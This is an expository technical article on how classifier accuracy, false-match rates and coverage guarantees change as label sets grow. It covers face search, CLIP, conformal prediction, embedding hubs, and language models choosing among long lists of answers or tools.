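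The researchers combined eight conventional classifiers with 21 methods for detecting unfamiliar images. They set each threshold so that 95 percent of ordinary images passed. Even the best combination accepted 64 percent of the unfamiliar images as members of one of the 1,000 categories. For one classifier, the lowest acceptance rate any method achieved was 3.8 times the lowest rate on NINCO, an earlier collection of unfamiliar images. Both tests used the same classifier and label set, so a safety claim based on NINCO would have been far too optimistic for the new images.

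The new images are probably harder than most that a classifier will be given, though, because the people who built ImageNet had mislabeled all of them. The share of close siblings among them is therefore not an estimate of the share among all categories that a customer might add.

A system can also perform worse when the mix of classes differs from the mix it was trained on. Slavutsky and Benjamini trained networks to decide whether two butterfly photographs show the same species. The family Nymphalidae made up 10 percent of the species in training and 90 percent in testing. They ran a similar experiment with celebrity faces, training on mostly people without blond hair and testing on mostly people with it. Their mathematical analysis shows that ordinary training can favor features that separate the majority's classes from one another, even if those features are of little use for the minority.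 Performance then drops when the minority becomes the majority, even though the individual classes are unchanged.

Training on many small random sets of classes, with a penalty for doing well on some sets and badly on others, reduced the problem. Small sets vary widely in composition, so the minority dominates some of them by chance. This method beat ordinary training by a statistically significant margin in both experiments, mostly because the network got better at telling apart different classes within the minority. The method doesn't require the developer to know in advance which trait will shift.

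### Sampling by group or by family

Stratified sampling can correct part of the problem without requiring the test to have the same mix of classes as the customer's label set. Developers divide the classes into groups, test enough classes from each, and combine the results according to the mix the customer will have. For the gallery with groups A and B, they would measure the three FMRs separately and put the customer's numbers into NIST's formula. They would then have to assume only that the new people from B resemble the tested people from B, rather than that the new people resemble the tested people overall.

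This takes a large sample because the number of pairs within a group shrinks with the square of the group's share. If B makes up 10 percent of a random sample of 1,000 people, those 100 people form only 4,950 of the 499,500 pairs. A test with no false matches among them would put an upper limit of about six in 10,000 on the FMR within B, which is 60 times the true rate of one in 100,000. If the FMR were that high and the gallery held 11,000 people from B, nearly every search for a stranger from B would return somebody. Under the rule of 30, measuring the true rate takes three million pairs, or about 2,450 people from B. A random sample would need about 24,500 people to include that many, so the developer has to recruit from B deliberately.

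The developer also has to choose the right groups. Sorting people by sex, age and race doesn't account for twins, who belong to the same group as thousands of people they don't resemble. As Slavutsky and Benjamini point out, developers usually don't know which trait will shift. As a rough check, a developer could borrow their idea of small random sets of classes and see how much accuracy varies between sets. If it varies much more than chance would explain, the result probably depends heavily on the mix of classes.

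Cluster sampling, in which the developer draws whole families of categories at random and tests every member, suits categories that come in families. For the classifier with 5,000 pairs of lookalikes, a test on 50 complete pairs gives an accuracy of 50 percent, the same as on the full list. The usual test on 100 categories drawn individually at random gives about 99.5 percent.

The developer must then keep families of similar categories together when projecting. If the developer rescores the 50 pairs using random sets of 50 categories, many categories lose their lookalike and accuracy rises to 75 percent. A curve through 75 percent at 50 categories and 50 percent at 100 would keep falling beyond 100, although accuracy on the full list is still 50 percent. If the developer removes whole pairs instead, accuracy is 50 percent with both 25 and 50 pairs, and the projection stays level. Only the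 number of unrelated categories needs extrapolating, because the test already includes every lookalike.

This method also has drawbacks. Members of a family tend to be similarly easy or hard, so a developer may learn little more about the remaining families from 100 categories in ten families than from ten categories. The developer also needs pictures of every member of the chosen families, including the rare ones that benchmarks leave out. The families must group the categories that the classifier confuses, and a hierarchy of names only partly predicts those confusions. In 45 percent of Rozumnyi and colleagues' images, the object was not a close sibling of the category that people had mistaken it for. The theory is also incomplete, because Zheng and colleagues leave cluster sampling and hierarchies of classes to future work.

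If the customer will keep adding classes after the test, the developer can state the limits of the claim for each group instead of for the whole label set. In the example with 9,000 people from A, the FPIR for B reaches 2 percent when the gallery holds about 1,900 people from B. An operator who wants to stay below that rate has to keep count of the people from B, because the total size of the gallery is a poor guide to the FPIR for B.

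## Whether a class keeps its score when others are added

An accuracy projection from fairly drawn test classes can still be wrong if adding classes changes the scores of the existing ones. The C^(k−1) formula is exact only for marginal classifiers, which score each class independently of the others. Whether a system is marginal depends on its design and on what its operator does when the label set grows.

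A nearest-match search that compares fixed embeddings, the lists of numbers a network computes from images, is marginal, meaning that a class's score doesn't depend on the other classes. The operator adds a class by storing one more embedding, so the distance between a husky photograph and the stored husky embedding is the same with 100 classes or 10,000.

A small change in design can make a class's score depend on the other classes. Suppose the system stores many photographs of each class and lets the ten closest to a new image vote, and that a husky photograph gets six votes for husky and four for wolf. The operator then adds malamutes, and five malamute photographs replace the five most distant of those ten, four of which were huskies. Husky now has two votes and wolf three, although the stored husky and wolf photographs are the same. Zheng and colleagues list this method, k-nearest neighbors,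 among the non-marginal classifiers, along with decision trees, logistic regression and multilayer neural networks. Face search algorithms that adjust their scores to the gallery are also non-marginal.

A neural network's score for a class may or may not change when other classes are added. If the developer freezes the network after training and uses it only to compute embeddings, the system is marginal for every class added later, as Slavutsky and Benjamini point out. If the developer retrains it on the longer list, every score can change. Developers can check whether the scores change by scoring the same images with a short list and a long one and comparing the raw scores of the classes that appear on both.

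### Softmax lowers every probability

Many classifiers turn their raw scores into probabilities with the softmax function. It raises the number e to the power of each score and divides each result by the sum of all the results, so the probabilities add up to 100 percent. The table shows three made-up scores for a husky photograph and how the probabilities change when the label set grows.

| Class | Raw score | Three classes | With malamute added | With 100 poor matches added |
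|---|---|---|---|---|
| Husky | 3 | 66.5% | 47.4% | 15.4% |
| Wolf | 2 | 24.5% | 17.4% | 5.7% |
| Fox | 1 | 9.0% | 6.4% | 2.1% |
| Malamute | 2.5 | – | 28.7% | – |
| Each poor match | 0 | – | – | 0.8% |

Every added class makes the sum larger, which lowers the probabilities of all the old classes by the same proportion. Husky is 2.7 times as probable as wolf in all three columns, and the order of husky, wolf and fox never changes.

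A correct top answer therefore becomes wrong only if an added class outscores the right one. A malamute class scoring 3.5 would do that, but a hundred poor matches would not. If the raw scores stay fixed, the C^(k−1) formula applies to a softmax classifier's top answer just as it does to a nearest-match search.

Adding classes can make a claim about a confidence threshold false even if the system makes no new mistakes in ranking the classes. If the operator acts only on answers with a probability above 50 percent, the system accepts the husky photograph with three classes and rejects it with 103, although husky still ranks first by a wide margin. Wrong answers lose probability too, so a fixed threshold becomes stricter as the list grows. The system then rejects more correct answers and accepts fewer mistakes among the old classes.

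Lowering the threshold to make up for the misses may let in more images that belong to no class on the list. *MOS* (2021) measured this with networks trained on 50 to 1,000 categories from ImageNet. With the threshold set so that 95 percent of images from known categories passed, the share of unfamiliar images that also passed rose from 17 percent with 50 categories to 77 percent with 1,000. Each network was trained separately, so retraining may account for some of the rise.

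Fixed raw scores don't guarantee stable accuracy. CLIP is a model that computes embeddings for images and phrases and picks the phrase closest to the image. Ren, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Delving into the Openness of CLIP*, gave it more class names to choose from without changing the model. With five kinds of insect as the only options, one version of CLIP labeled 81.2 percent of insect photographs correctly. With 95 other class names on the list, it labeled 57.0 percent correctly. Accuracy on flowers fell by only about half a point on average as the list grew, while accuracy on medium-sized mammals fell by 21 points.

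All of these losses come from competition, which the formula is meant to describe. CLIP is vulnerable to competition because the median gap between the similarity of the right name and that of the best wrong name was only 0.005, when right names had an average similarity of 0.26. Ren and colleagues searched a dictionary for the most harmful additions and found that adding "bitmap", "automobile insurance" and "equidae" lowered accuracy on a ten-class test by 52.7 points. The old classes kept their scores there too, but no projection from randomly drawn classes would have predicted the drop, because the three words were chosen to do damage.

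### A coverage guarantee when the list grows

Some developers use conformal prediction to give a classifier a formal guarantee. The classifier returns a set of classes instead of one, and the developer sets a cutoff so that the set contains the right class for a chosen share of new items. Coverage is the share of items whose set contains the right class.

To get 90 percent coverage, the developer might take 999 labeled images, measure how poorly the right class scored on each, and use the 900th smallest of these values as the cutoff. A new image from the same source then has at least a 90 percent chance of falling within the cutoff. This guarantee holds however accurate the classifier is, as long as the new images and their scores are produced in the same way as those used for calibration. A longer label list can violate that condition.

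Sharma and Dutta (2026), in *Does Marginal Coverage Guarantee Class-Conditional Safety for Zero-Shot VLMs Under Shift?*, tested this with CLIP and two similar image-text models, OpenCLIP and SigLIP. They calibrated each model on a list of 250, 500 or 750 ImageNet categories and then expanded the list to all 1,000. The test images came only from the original categories, so the added categories were never the right answer.

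They compared two rules for building the set. LAC keeps every class whose softmax probability exceeds a cutoff. APS adds classes from most to least probable as long as their total probability stays within a cutoff. The table gives the loss of coverage in percentage points, averaged over ten random choices of the original categories.

| List grows from | LAC: CLIP | LAC: OpenCLIP | LAC: SigLIP | APS: CLIP | APS: OpenCLIP | APS: SigLIP |
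|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 750 to 1,000 | 1.8 | 1.5 | 1.7 | 0.0 | 0.7 | 0.5 |
| 500 to 1,000 | 5.0 | 4.3 | 4.5 | 0.1 | 1.9 | 1.0 |
| 250 to 1,000 | 12.4 | 10.6 | 10.7 | 0.2 | 3.7 | 1.6 |

After 750 classes were added, coverage under LAC was about 78 to 80 percent instead of 90, while coverage under APS fell by at most 3.7 points. The number of classes only quadrupled, which is a small extrapolation ratio by the standards of face search.

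The husky photograph shows why the rules differ. With three classes and a LAC cutoff of 20 percent, the set contains husky and wolf. After the hundred poor matches are added, no class reaches 20 percent and the set is empty. Under APS, husky's running total is just its own probability, because no class ranks above it. That total falls from 66.5 to 15.4 percent, so husky stays in the set. APS drops the right class only when added classes outrank it and raise its total.

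But APS can keep its coverage by returning very large sets. With an APS cutoff of 95 percent, the three-class list again gives husky and wolf. With 103 classes, the running total climbs so slowly that the set includes husky, wolf, fox and about 93 of the poor matches. A buyer who hears that coverage held up after an expansion should ask how large the sets became.

Recalibrating with the longer list restored coverage to about 90 percent. When the model is frozen and the images still come from the old classes, recalibrating takes little work because the developer can rescore the same labeled images. If customers start submitting images of the new classes, the developer will also need labeled examples of those.

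Another way around the problem is to threshold a score that doesn't depend on the list of classes. SigLIP was built to calculate each class's probability from that class's raw score alone. Sharma and Dutta converted these to softmax probabilities for the expansion test. If they had applied LAC to the original probabilities, adding classes could not have changed the coverage, because the right class would have kept its probability. The sets would have grown instead, just as a face search with a fixed threshold returns more wrong people from a larger gallery. APS doesn't work with the original probabilities, which don't add up to 100 percent. On ordinary ImageNet photographs, it returned an average of 568 of the 1,000 classes.

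### Retraining on the longer list

Retraining can change even how the old classes rank for a given photograph. The new network may label a photograph "wolf" that the old one labeled "husky", although both classes were on the original list. Retraining can also correct the old network's mistakes, so accuracy on the old classes may rise as the list grows, which is impossible for a marginal classifier.

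Zheng and colleagues tested their projections on three non-marginal classifiers of printed characters in Telugu, an Indian script: a deep neural network, logistic regression and a linear support vector machine (SVM). The last two separate classes with flat boundaries and don't learn features. The full dataset had 400 characters, with 50 training and 50 test images of each. They drew 100 characters at random, then 20 from those 100, and trained each classifier separately on each set. They projected with ClassExReg and both versions of kernel density estimation (KDE).

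| Classes tested → projected | Classifier | True accuracy | ClassExReg | KDE, biased rule | KDE, unbiased rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 → 100 | Deep network | 99.1% | 99.1% | 71.4% | 65.1% |
| 20 → 100 | Logistic regression | 84.9% | 89.8% | 84.1% | 81.6% |
| 20 → 100 | SVM | 75.8% | 81.9% | 65.4% | 57.7% |
| 20 → 400 | Deep network | 98.6% | 96.1% | 49.0% | 38.6% |
| 20 → 400 | Logistic regression | 71.1% | 88.2% | 74.7% | 70.2% |
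| 20 → 400 | SVM | 54.5% | 67.3% | 51.6% | 40.7% |
| 100 → 400 | Deep network | 98.6% | 98.4% | 89.1% | 86.3% |
| 100 → 400 | Logistic regression | 71.1% | 72.1% | 70.9% | 67.8% |
| 100 → 400 | SVM | 54.5% | 59.7% | 43.7% | 35.3% |

Projections from 20 characters put the deep network's accuracy on all 400 at between 39 and 96 percent, depending on the method. Its actual accuracy was 98.6 percent. For logistic regression, ClassExReg projected 88 percent, but the actual accuracy was 71 percent. Every method was far off for at least one of the two classifiers.

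Most of the error in the low KDE projections probably comes from KDE itself rather than from retraining. The deep network's accuracy was 99.1 percent with 100 characters. If its scores stayed fixed as characters were added, accuracy with 400 would be 96.3 percent in the worst case for random classes, where all images are equally hard. Both KDE projections from 100 characters are well below that, so they are too low even for a marginal classifier with this accuracy.

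ClassExReg's errors give a better hint of what retraining does. Its predictions were always slightly too low for the deep network and always too high for logistic regression and the SVM. This would make sense if the deep network learned better features from more characters and the other two couldn't. But the sets of characters overlap, and Zheng and colleagues used only one random draw because retraining the deep network took too long. An unusual choice of 20 characters could explain much of the 17-point error for logistic regression.

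A projection will probably be too pessimistic for a network that can learn new features. Suppose two characters differ only in a small stroke, and only one of them is among the 20 in the test. The network can separate those 20 without detecting the stroke, so the absent character would outscore the right one if the developer added it without retraining. The projection assumes that such rivals will appear as the list grows. A network trained on all 400 characters has examples of both and can learn to detect the stroke. It also has 20,000 training images instead of 1,000, and what it learns from one character can help with others.

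Slavutsky and Benjamini likewise expect a representation that adapts to new classes to be more accurate than a fixed one. They suggest using the projection to measure how much it adapts. If the projection for a fixed representation is 80 percent and the retrained network scores 90 percent, the ten-point difference is an estimate of what adaptation contributed. It includes any error in the projection, so a difference of a few points at a high extrapolation ratio means little. They also report good preliminary results for their method on logistic regression, although that classifier isn't marginal.

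Even a pessimistic projection of average accuracy can be unsafe to rely on, because retraining can raise the average while making the classifier worse at a class it used to recognize reliably. The old test results don't rule this out, because they are for a network the operator no longer uses. The developer has to test the old classes again after each retraining.

### Classes that attract many wrong items

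In embedding spaces, a few stored items, called hubs, are often the closest match for a surprisingly large share of searches. In a collection of bedroom photographs described in *GICDM* (2026), each photograph was on average among the five nearest neighbors of five photographs, but one was among the five nearest neighbors of 62, many of which showed rather different scenes. *Cross Modal Retrieval with Querybank Normalisation* (2021) found the same pattern in searches for videos by text description, where several systems returned a few videos extremely often and others never. According to *High-Dimensional Concentration and Retrieval Instability in Embedding Spaces* (2026), hubs become more pronounced as embeddings get longer, whatever the distribution of the data.

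The C^(k−1) formula still holds when some classes are hubs. A hub's score for an image depends only on the hub's and the image's embeddings, so the classifier remains marginal. The formula requires the wrong classes to be independent draws for each item, and an item's favorability already includes the chance of drawing a hub. It doesn't require errors on different items to be independent.

Hubs make the result of a single test less reliable. Suppose one class in 1,000 is a hub, each hub outscores the right class on a random half of all items, and no other class ever does. Every item then has a favorability of 0.9995, and the formula gives an expected accuracy of about 95 percent with 100 classes. With 10,000 classes there are about ten hubs, and expected accuracy is below 1 percent. The formula is right on average, but about nine out of ten random sets of 100 classes contain no hub. The classifier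 scores 100 percent on those sets, so a developer who tests on one has no errors from which to project. Most of the other sets contain one hub, and the classifier scores about 50 percent on them.

Hubs, which resemble many other classes, make a measured false match rate (FMR) less certain than the number of pairs suggests. Khazem (2026), in *Identities, Not Pairs*, studied systems that decide whether two images show the same thing, such as a product, landmark, bird or car. Thresholds taken directly from the scores of all pairs gave an FMR of up to 2.87 times the target. A stricter method, which adds a 95 percent confidence limit but treats the pairs as independent, missed its target in up to 55 percent of calibration samples.

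Khazem gives a formula for the extra uncertainty. With m people or objects and a false match rate of α, the standard error is larger than independent pairs would imply by a factor of:

√(1 + 2(m − 2)κα/(1 − α))

Here κ measures how unequal the individual false match rates are. It is their variance divided by the square of their average, so it is zero if everyone has the same rate. In the earlier example where one person in 1,000 causes all the false matches, κ is about 250. A test on 1,000 people then has a standard error about 3.3 times as large as it would be if the pairs were independent, so its 499,500 pairs give the same precision as about 46,000 independent ones.

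A developer can reduce this problem by checking whether a new image is a hub. Khazem compares the new pair's score with the scores of all calibration pairs and with each new image's scores against every calibration image. If one of the new images is a hub, it scores highly against many calibration images, so its score in the new pair no longer stands out. With 1,000 calibration images of different things, this method can guarantee a false match rate as low as about one in 500,000, averaged over possible calibration samples. A threshold based only on the calibration images can guarantee about one in 500 if hubs that match everything are possible. Both guarantees assume that new and calibration images come from the same population.

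A developer can also create hubs by accident. CLIP tends to place images and phrases in separate regions of its embedding space, and some developers try to improve it by shifting the two regions together. Sato, Kiyama and colleagues (2026), in *When Modality Gap Reduction Fails*, showed that a simple shift gives each class name a fixed bonus or penalty, which is the same for every image before the scores are rescaled. At the settings with the lowest accuracy, the shift turned 33,804 correct answers across ten datasets into wrong ones. On average, five class names in each dataset accounted for 67 percent of these wrong answers. This concentration is less striking in the two datasets with only ten classes, where five names are half the total. When Sato and colleagues subtracted the bonuses, the answers became less concentrated in every dataset, and most datasets regained some of the lost accuracy.

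Corrections for hubs can themselves make a classifier non-marginal, depending on which data they use. *Hubness Reduction with Dual Bank Sinkhorn Normalization for Cross-Modal Retrieval* (2025) describes methods that give each stored item its own weight to offset its advantage. One of the corrections that Khazem tested lowers a pair's similarity according to how close each image is to its ten nearest neighbors in a separate, fixed collection. Adding classes doesn't change that collection, so the old classes keep their corrected scores and the C^(k−1) formula still applies. If the ten neighbors instead come from the current label set, every new class can lower the scores of the old ones.

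## Language models choosing from a list of labels

A large language model choosing from a list receives the item and all the options as one text, so each option can affect how the model processes the others. For example, a hospital might give it a patient's notes and a numbered list of diagnoses, and ask for the number of the best match. If the list has only "pneumonia", the model may choose it for a patient with a bacterial lung infection. If someone adds "bacterial pneumonia", then "pneumonia" seems to cover only the other kinds. Adding labels also lengthens the prompt and moves some options further from the top, and either change can affect the answer.

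If a language model's score for one label depends on the other labels in the list, the model isn't marginal and the C^(k−1) formula may not hold. Accuracy falls as the list grows even for marginal classifiers, because each added label competes with the correct one, so a fall doesn't show that a model isn't marginal. Better evidence is a change in the model's choice when the options are reordered, or when they are split into groups whose winners then compete. A marginal classifier gives each option a fixed score, so the same option wins in any order and any grouping.

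### Law exams with 4 to 32 options

In *LEXAM*, Fan, Ni and colleagues (2025) built a test from law exams at the University of Zurich. One experiment used 385 questions with five statements each, and each answer option was a combination of statements, such as "i, iii and iv". Seven models from 2024 and 2025 answered the same questions with 4, 8, 16 and 32 options, and every model's accuracy fell as the list grew. Gemini 2.5 Pro dropped from 68.6 to 35.6 percent, and DeepSeek-V3 from 58.6 to 16.0 percent.

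Gemini's four-option score of 68.6 percent is consistent with very different accuracies with 32 options. If every question is equally hard, accuracy with 32 options is 0.686 raised to the power 31/3, or about 2 percent. If Gemini instead answers some questions correctly every time and guesses at random on the rest, the first group must make up 58 percent of the questions. With 32 options, it would guess one in 32 of the rest correctly instead of one in four, for an accuracy of about 59 percent. The measured accuracy, 35.6 percent, lies between these projections.

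How the researchers made the options helps explain the result. Five statements can be combined in 2^5 = 32 ways, one of which is right. The researchers drew the wrong options at random from the other 31, so the 32-option list contains every possible answer. Five of the wrong combinations are near misses, differing from the right one in a single statement. The full list contains all five, but about 58 percent of random four-option lists contain none.

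A projection can take this into account. Suppose the model judges each statement separately, is equally likely to be right about each, and picks the listed combination that agrees best with its judgments, breaking ties at random. It would have to judge about 80 percent of statements correctly to score 68.6 percent with four options. The table compares this projection with the two simpler ones.

| Options | Gemini 2.5 Pro, measured | All questions equally hard | Knows or guesses | Judges each statement |
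|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 69% | 69% | 69% | 69% |
| 8 | 52% | 42% | 63% | 53% |
| 16 | 45% | 15% | 61% | 40% |
| 32 | 36% | 2% | 59% | 32% |

The last projection uses only the four-option score and the rule for making options, and it is never off by more than five points. It also keeps each option's score fixed, because that score is the number of statements on which the option agrees with the model's judgments. Gemini's large drop is therefore weak evidence that the longer list itself worsened the model's judgments. For DeepSeek-V3, the same calculation projects 22 percent with 32 options, but the measured figure was 16 percent. The longer list may have worsened that model's judgments, or some statements may be much harder than others.

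Fan and colleagues also tested newer models on a separate set of 16-option questions. OpenAI's GPT-5.2, from December 2025, scored 52.5 percent, and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6, from February 2026, scored 52.4 percent. These scores aren't comparable with Gemini's 45 percent because the questions differ from the 385 above. The researchers varied the list length only for the seven older models.

### One misspelled sentence among a hundred

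In *Pushing the Boundaries of Multiple Choice Evaluation to One Hundred Options*, Lee and Son (2026) asked five models to find the one Korean sentence with a spelling or spacing error among up to 99 correct ones. They used 30 faulty sentences and ran 1,000 trials for each faulty sentence at each list length, drawing new correct sentences and shuffling the order every time. The correct sentences came from either an easy pool of shorter, simpler sentences or a full pool that also included more complex ones. All five models date from 2025, and three come from Korean companies.

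| Model | 4 options, full pool | 10 options, full pool | 100 options, full pool | 100 options, easy pool |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro preview | 98.8% | 96.5% | 85.7% | 99.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 97.3% | 95.3% | 71.7% | 98.1% |
| A.X 4.0 | 89.0% | 79.8% | 56.6% | 95.1% |
| HyperCLOVA X Think | 92.6% | 81.3% | 21.2% | 80.0% |
| EXAONE 4.0 | 81.2% | 64.1% | 14.0% | 71.4% |

(An appendix gives 82.7 percent instead of 85.7 for Gemini 3 Pro.)

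With four options, HyperCLOVA scored higher than A.X and only six points lower than Gemini 3 Pro. With 100 options, it scored 35 points lower than A.X and 64 points lower than Gemini. Projecting from the four-option score, on the assumption that the model either identifies the correct label or picks one at random, would have given HyperCLOVA 90 percent with 100 options, more than four times its actual score.

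Comparing the two pools separates the effect of the number of options from that of their difficulty. The last two columns use the same faulty sentences and the same number of options, but HyperCLOVA's accuracy differs by 59 points.

Lee and Son also tested whether long prompts lowered the models' accuracy. They tried eight versions of the prompt, each with irrelevant text, such as an article on astronomy or rows of symbols, added before or after the question. With 100 options from the full pool, none of these versions lowered either Gemini model's accuracy by more than 0.2 points, and some raised it. Length alone therefore doesn't explain why the Gemini models did worse with more options. HyperCLOVA was much more sensitive, with irrelevant English text lowering its accuracy by up to 48 points with 100 easy options, while a meaningless Korean list lowered it by at most two.

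The weaker models also favored sentences near the top of the list. With 100 options from the full pool, HyperCLOVA chose one of the first ten sentences 53 percentage points more often than the right answer appeared among them. The excess was 31 points for EXAONE and less than three for each Gemini model. A weak model may choose early options when it can't tell the sentences apart. If so, its score also depends on where the right answer is in the list.

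The 1,000 trials per faulty sentence give precise results for these 30 errors, but 30 is a small sample of all Korean spelling errors. The 95 percent confidence interval for Gemini 3 Pro with 100 options, which accounts for differences between the errors, is about 77 to 95 percent. The experiment also covers only one task in one language.

### Changing the order and splitting the list

*Overwhelmed by Choice* (Lin, Seth and colleagues, 2026) tested longer lists. On a diagnosis task based on hospital records, GPT-5.4, an OpenAI model from March 2026, was 98.5 percent accurate with five options. Its accuracy fell to 77.5 percent with 160 options, 68.0 percent with 320 and 49.0 percent with 640. Three smaller models with public weights scored 9 percent or less with 640 options.

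GPT-5.4's accuracy fell 9.5 points when the list grew by 160 options and another 19 points when it grew by 320 more, so each added option lowered accuracy by about the same amount. Under the C^(k−1) formula, each added option should lower accuracy less than the one before. This is weak evidence that the scores weren't fixed, because the researchers used only 200 questions and chance could hide a modest flattening of the curve.

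The researchers attribute the losses mainly to falling confidence in the right option. In one small model, Llama-3.1-8B, the right option's score dropped sharply as the list grew, while the scores of wrong options stayed fairly stable. But these scores are logarithms of probabilities, and softmax probabilities fall as options are added even if the raw scores are fixed. The highest score among the wrong options can still hold steady, because a longer list tends to include a stronger wrong option. A marginal classifier could therefore show the same pattern.

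Their experiments on order are more convincing. They kept the wrong options the same and moved the right one to different places in the list. The later it appeared, the less often Llama chose it, and the effect was stronger in longer lists. With 160 diagnoses, three small models took between 46 and 81 percent of their answers from the first fifth of the list, although the right answers were spread evenly across the list.

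Lin and colleagues divided the options into small groups, had the model pick a winner from each, and repeated this with the winners until one was left. With 160 options, this raised Llama's accuracy by about 20 points both on the diagnoses and on a task of choosing relevant passages. Showing the full list in several shuffled orders and combining the answers helped about as much. Llama's scores for the options must therefore have depended on how the list was presented.

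The researchers tried to rule out prompt length as the cause of the loss by adding up to 7,520 tokens (word fragments) of irrelevant text. This barely lowered accuracy on the passage task, but on the diagnosis task it lowered the average accuracy of three small models by 2.5 to 6.5 points. Going from five to 160 diagnoses adds more text than that, roughly 9,000 to 16,000 tokens depending on the length of the wrong options. Length could therefore account for more of the loss on the diagnosis task than this test measured, although most of the losses were far larger than those caused by the irrelevant text. Phi-4-mini's accuracy, for example, fell from 85 to 9 percent.

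### Medical questions with wrong answers added one at a time

Models can lose accuracy even on very short lists. In *CLEAR*, Guo, Yan and colleagues (2026) tested 17 models on two sets of medical exam questions and a set of real cases from the *Journal of the American Medical Association*. They started with the right answer and one wrong one, then added the other wrong answers one at a time, up to three or four. The chat version of GPT-5.2 scored above 90 percent on US licensing exam questions when the list had only one wrong answer.

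Each added wrong answer lowered accuracy. Qwen 2.5 72B, an open model from 2024, lost about seven points on the licensing questions when the researchers added a second wrong answer, and about four when they added a third. On the real cases it lost 10 points and then seven. The C^(k−1) formula predicts these shrinking losses, so they aren't evidence that the scores changed. They are also weak evidence about long lists, because the researchers used only the wrong answers that came with each question. Asking models to reason step by step didn't reduce the loss per added answer, and with three wrong answers it lowered GPT-5.2's accuracy by 10 to 13 points.

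Guo and colleagues then replaced the right answer with "None of the above", which turns the question into an open-set search. With three wrong answers from the real cases, GPT-5.2 chose "None of the above" about half the time and a wrong answer otherwise. This is equivalent to a face search with an FPIR of about 50 percent and only three people in the gallery. As the number of wrong answers grew, GPT-5.2's rate of correct rejection fell three to four times as fast as its accuracy on questions that included the right answer. A projection of closed-set accuracy would miss most of this decline.

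The wording of the rejection option also mattered. GPT-5.2 chose "I don't know" only about 25 percent of the time when it replaced "None of the above", and "I need assistance" about 20 percent of the time. The wrong answers were the same in all three versions, so a developer can't assume that a rejection rate measured with one label will hold for another.

In a further test, the researchers offered "I don't know" alongside "None of the above". If each option's score stayed fixed, a new option could only take answers away from the old ones. But on the real cases, 13 of the 17 models hardly used the new option and instead shifted between the old ones, some towards "None of the above" and others towards wrong answers. For GPT-5.2, wrong answers rose by 3 points on the real cases and fell by 2 on the licensing questions. Changes that small could be chance in a sample of 400 questions, but some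 small models shifted by 10 to 30 points. The researchers also changed the instructions to explain when to choose "I don't know", so the extra option may not be the only cause.

### Choosing among tools

Many language models now work as agents that carry out tasks by calling tools such as a calendar search or a payment system. The model reads a description of each tool and picks one, so the list of tools is its label set. Developers often add tools after testing.

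Several studies found that accuracy falls as the list grows. *Self-Evolving Agents via Likelihood-Guided Tool-Space Optimization* (2026) reports that the accuracy of Qwen2.5-7B, a small model from 2024, fell from 67.7 percent with 15 tools to 50.8 percent with 120. In *JTPRO* (2026), GPT-5, released in August 2025, chose the right tool 73.0 percent of the time with 500 tools and 67.7 percent with 1,000. *EarthVerse* (2026) reports that agents analyzing environmental data scored 9.8 points lower with 170 tools than with six. The decline wasn't steady, possibly because an added tool can help with the task as well as make the right one harder to pick.

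According to Anthropic's documentation, accuracy declines once a model has more than 30 to 50 tools loaded. Developers can shorten the list by having the model search for relevant tools first. Anthropic reports that this raised accuracy in internal tests with large tool libraries from 49 to 74 percent for Claude Opus 4 and from 79.5 to 88.1 percent for Claude Opus 4.5, both released in 2025.

Showing GPT-5.4 fewer tools has had mixed results. According to VentureBeat, OpenAI found that tool search gave the same accuracy on 250 tasks as showing the model every tool from 36 servers, and used 47 percent fewer tokens. *TRACER* (2026) describes a method for picking a shortlist of five tools from 128. The shortlist improved GPT-5.4's choices by 4.7 points and made practically no difference to Grok-4, a 2025 model from xAI. On a set of banking tasks, both models did better with the full list than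 with any of the shortlists.

A shortlist can lower accuracy by leaving out the right tool. *How Many Tools Should an LLM Agent See?* (Repantis, Gawde and colleagues, 2026) compared a fixed shortlist of five tools with one that varied in length and averaged about two. When the right tool was on the list, Claude Sonnet 4.6 chose it 87.1 percent of the time from the fixed list and 93.1 percent from the variable list. But the variable list left out the right tool more often, especially for harder requests, so the two percentages cover different sets of requests. Over all 120 requests, the model chose the right tool slightly more often from the fixed list, 73.3 percent of the time compared with 71.7 percent.

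*When Single-Agent with Skills Replace Multi-Agent Systems and When They Fail* (Li, 2026) reports a much steeper fall in accuracy. GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini, both from 2024, chose among up to 200 skills, which are written instructions for tasks such as adding numbers. Accuracy stayed above 90 percent with up to 20 skills but dropped to about 20 percent with 200.

Fixed scores can hardly explain such a steep fall. Li gives an accuracy of about 95 percent with 20 skills drawn from the 200. If a task's right skill has just one stronger rival among the other 199, that rival will appear in 9.5 percent of such draws. With an error rate of 5 percent, at most 52 percent of tasks could then have a stronger rival. Accuracy with all 200 skills would therefore be at least 48 percent. The measured accuracy was 20 percent, which suggests that the long list itself made the models worse at choosing. But this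 argument depends heavily on the 95 percent figure. If accuracy with 20 skills was actually 90 percent, every task could have one stronger rival, and fixed scores could explain even an accuracy of zero with all 200.

Accuracy also falls when descriptions are similar. In a separate experiment, Li found that both models chose correctly every time among 20 clearly different skills. When the 20 consisted of ten skills and a lookalike for each, such as "compute average" beside "calculate sum", accuracy was 18 to 30 points lower.

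Unlike most developers of face search, the developer of an agent can usually test with the full list of tools, because the text of every existing tool is available. The test should present the tools in several shuffled orders. The developer must still project accuracy for tools that customers will add later, and can prepare for those by writing lookalikes of the existing tools and adding them to the test.

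## What a safety claim needs beyond average accuracy

Even an exact projection of closed-set accuracy doesn't measure performance on searches whose right answer is missing. Closed-set accuracy also depends only on how scores rank within each search, but an operator usually has to set one threshold for all searches.

Two face search systems can have the same closed-set accuracy but differ in how well a single threshold separates enrolled people from strangers. Suppose both systems always rank the right person first when that person is enrolled, so their closed-set accuracy is 100 percent. In the first system, the right person scores 0.9 in bright photographs and 0.6 in dark ones, while the best wrong match, including any match for a stranger, scores 0.7 and 0.4. A threshold just below 0.6 finds enrolled people in dark photographs, but it also falsely matches every stranger in a bright photograph.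 A threshold of 0.8 prevents those false matches but misses every enrolled person in a dark photograph. The second system scores right people at 0.9 and wrong people at 0.4 in any light, so a threshold of 0.8 avoids both errors.

### When few people are on the list

Suppose the police scan 100,000 passers-by, ten of whom are on a watchlist, with a system that has an FPIR of 0.1 percent and an FNIR of 10 percent. The system finds nine of the ten and wrongly flags about 100 of the other 99,990 people. It handles 99.9 percent of passers-by correctly, but only about 8 percent of its alerts are right.

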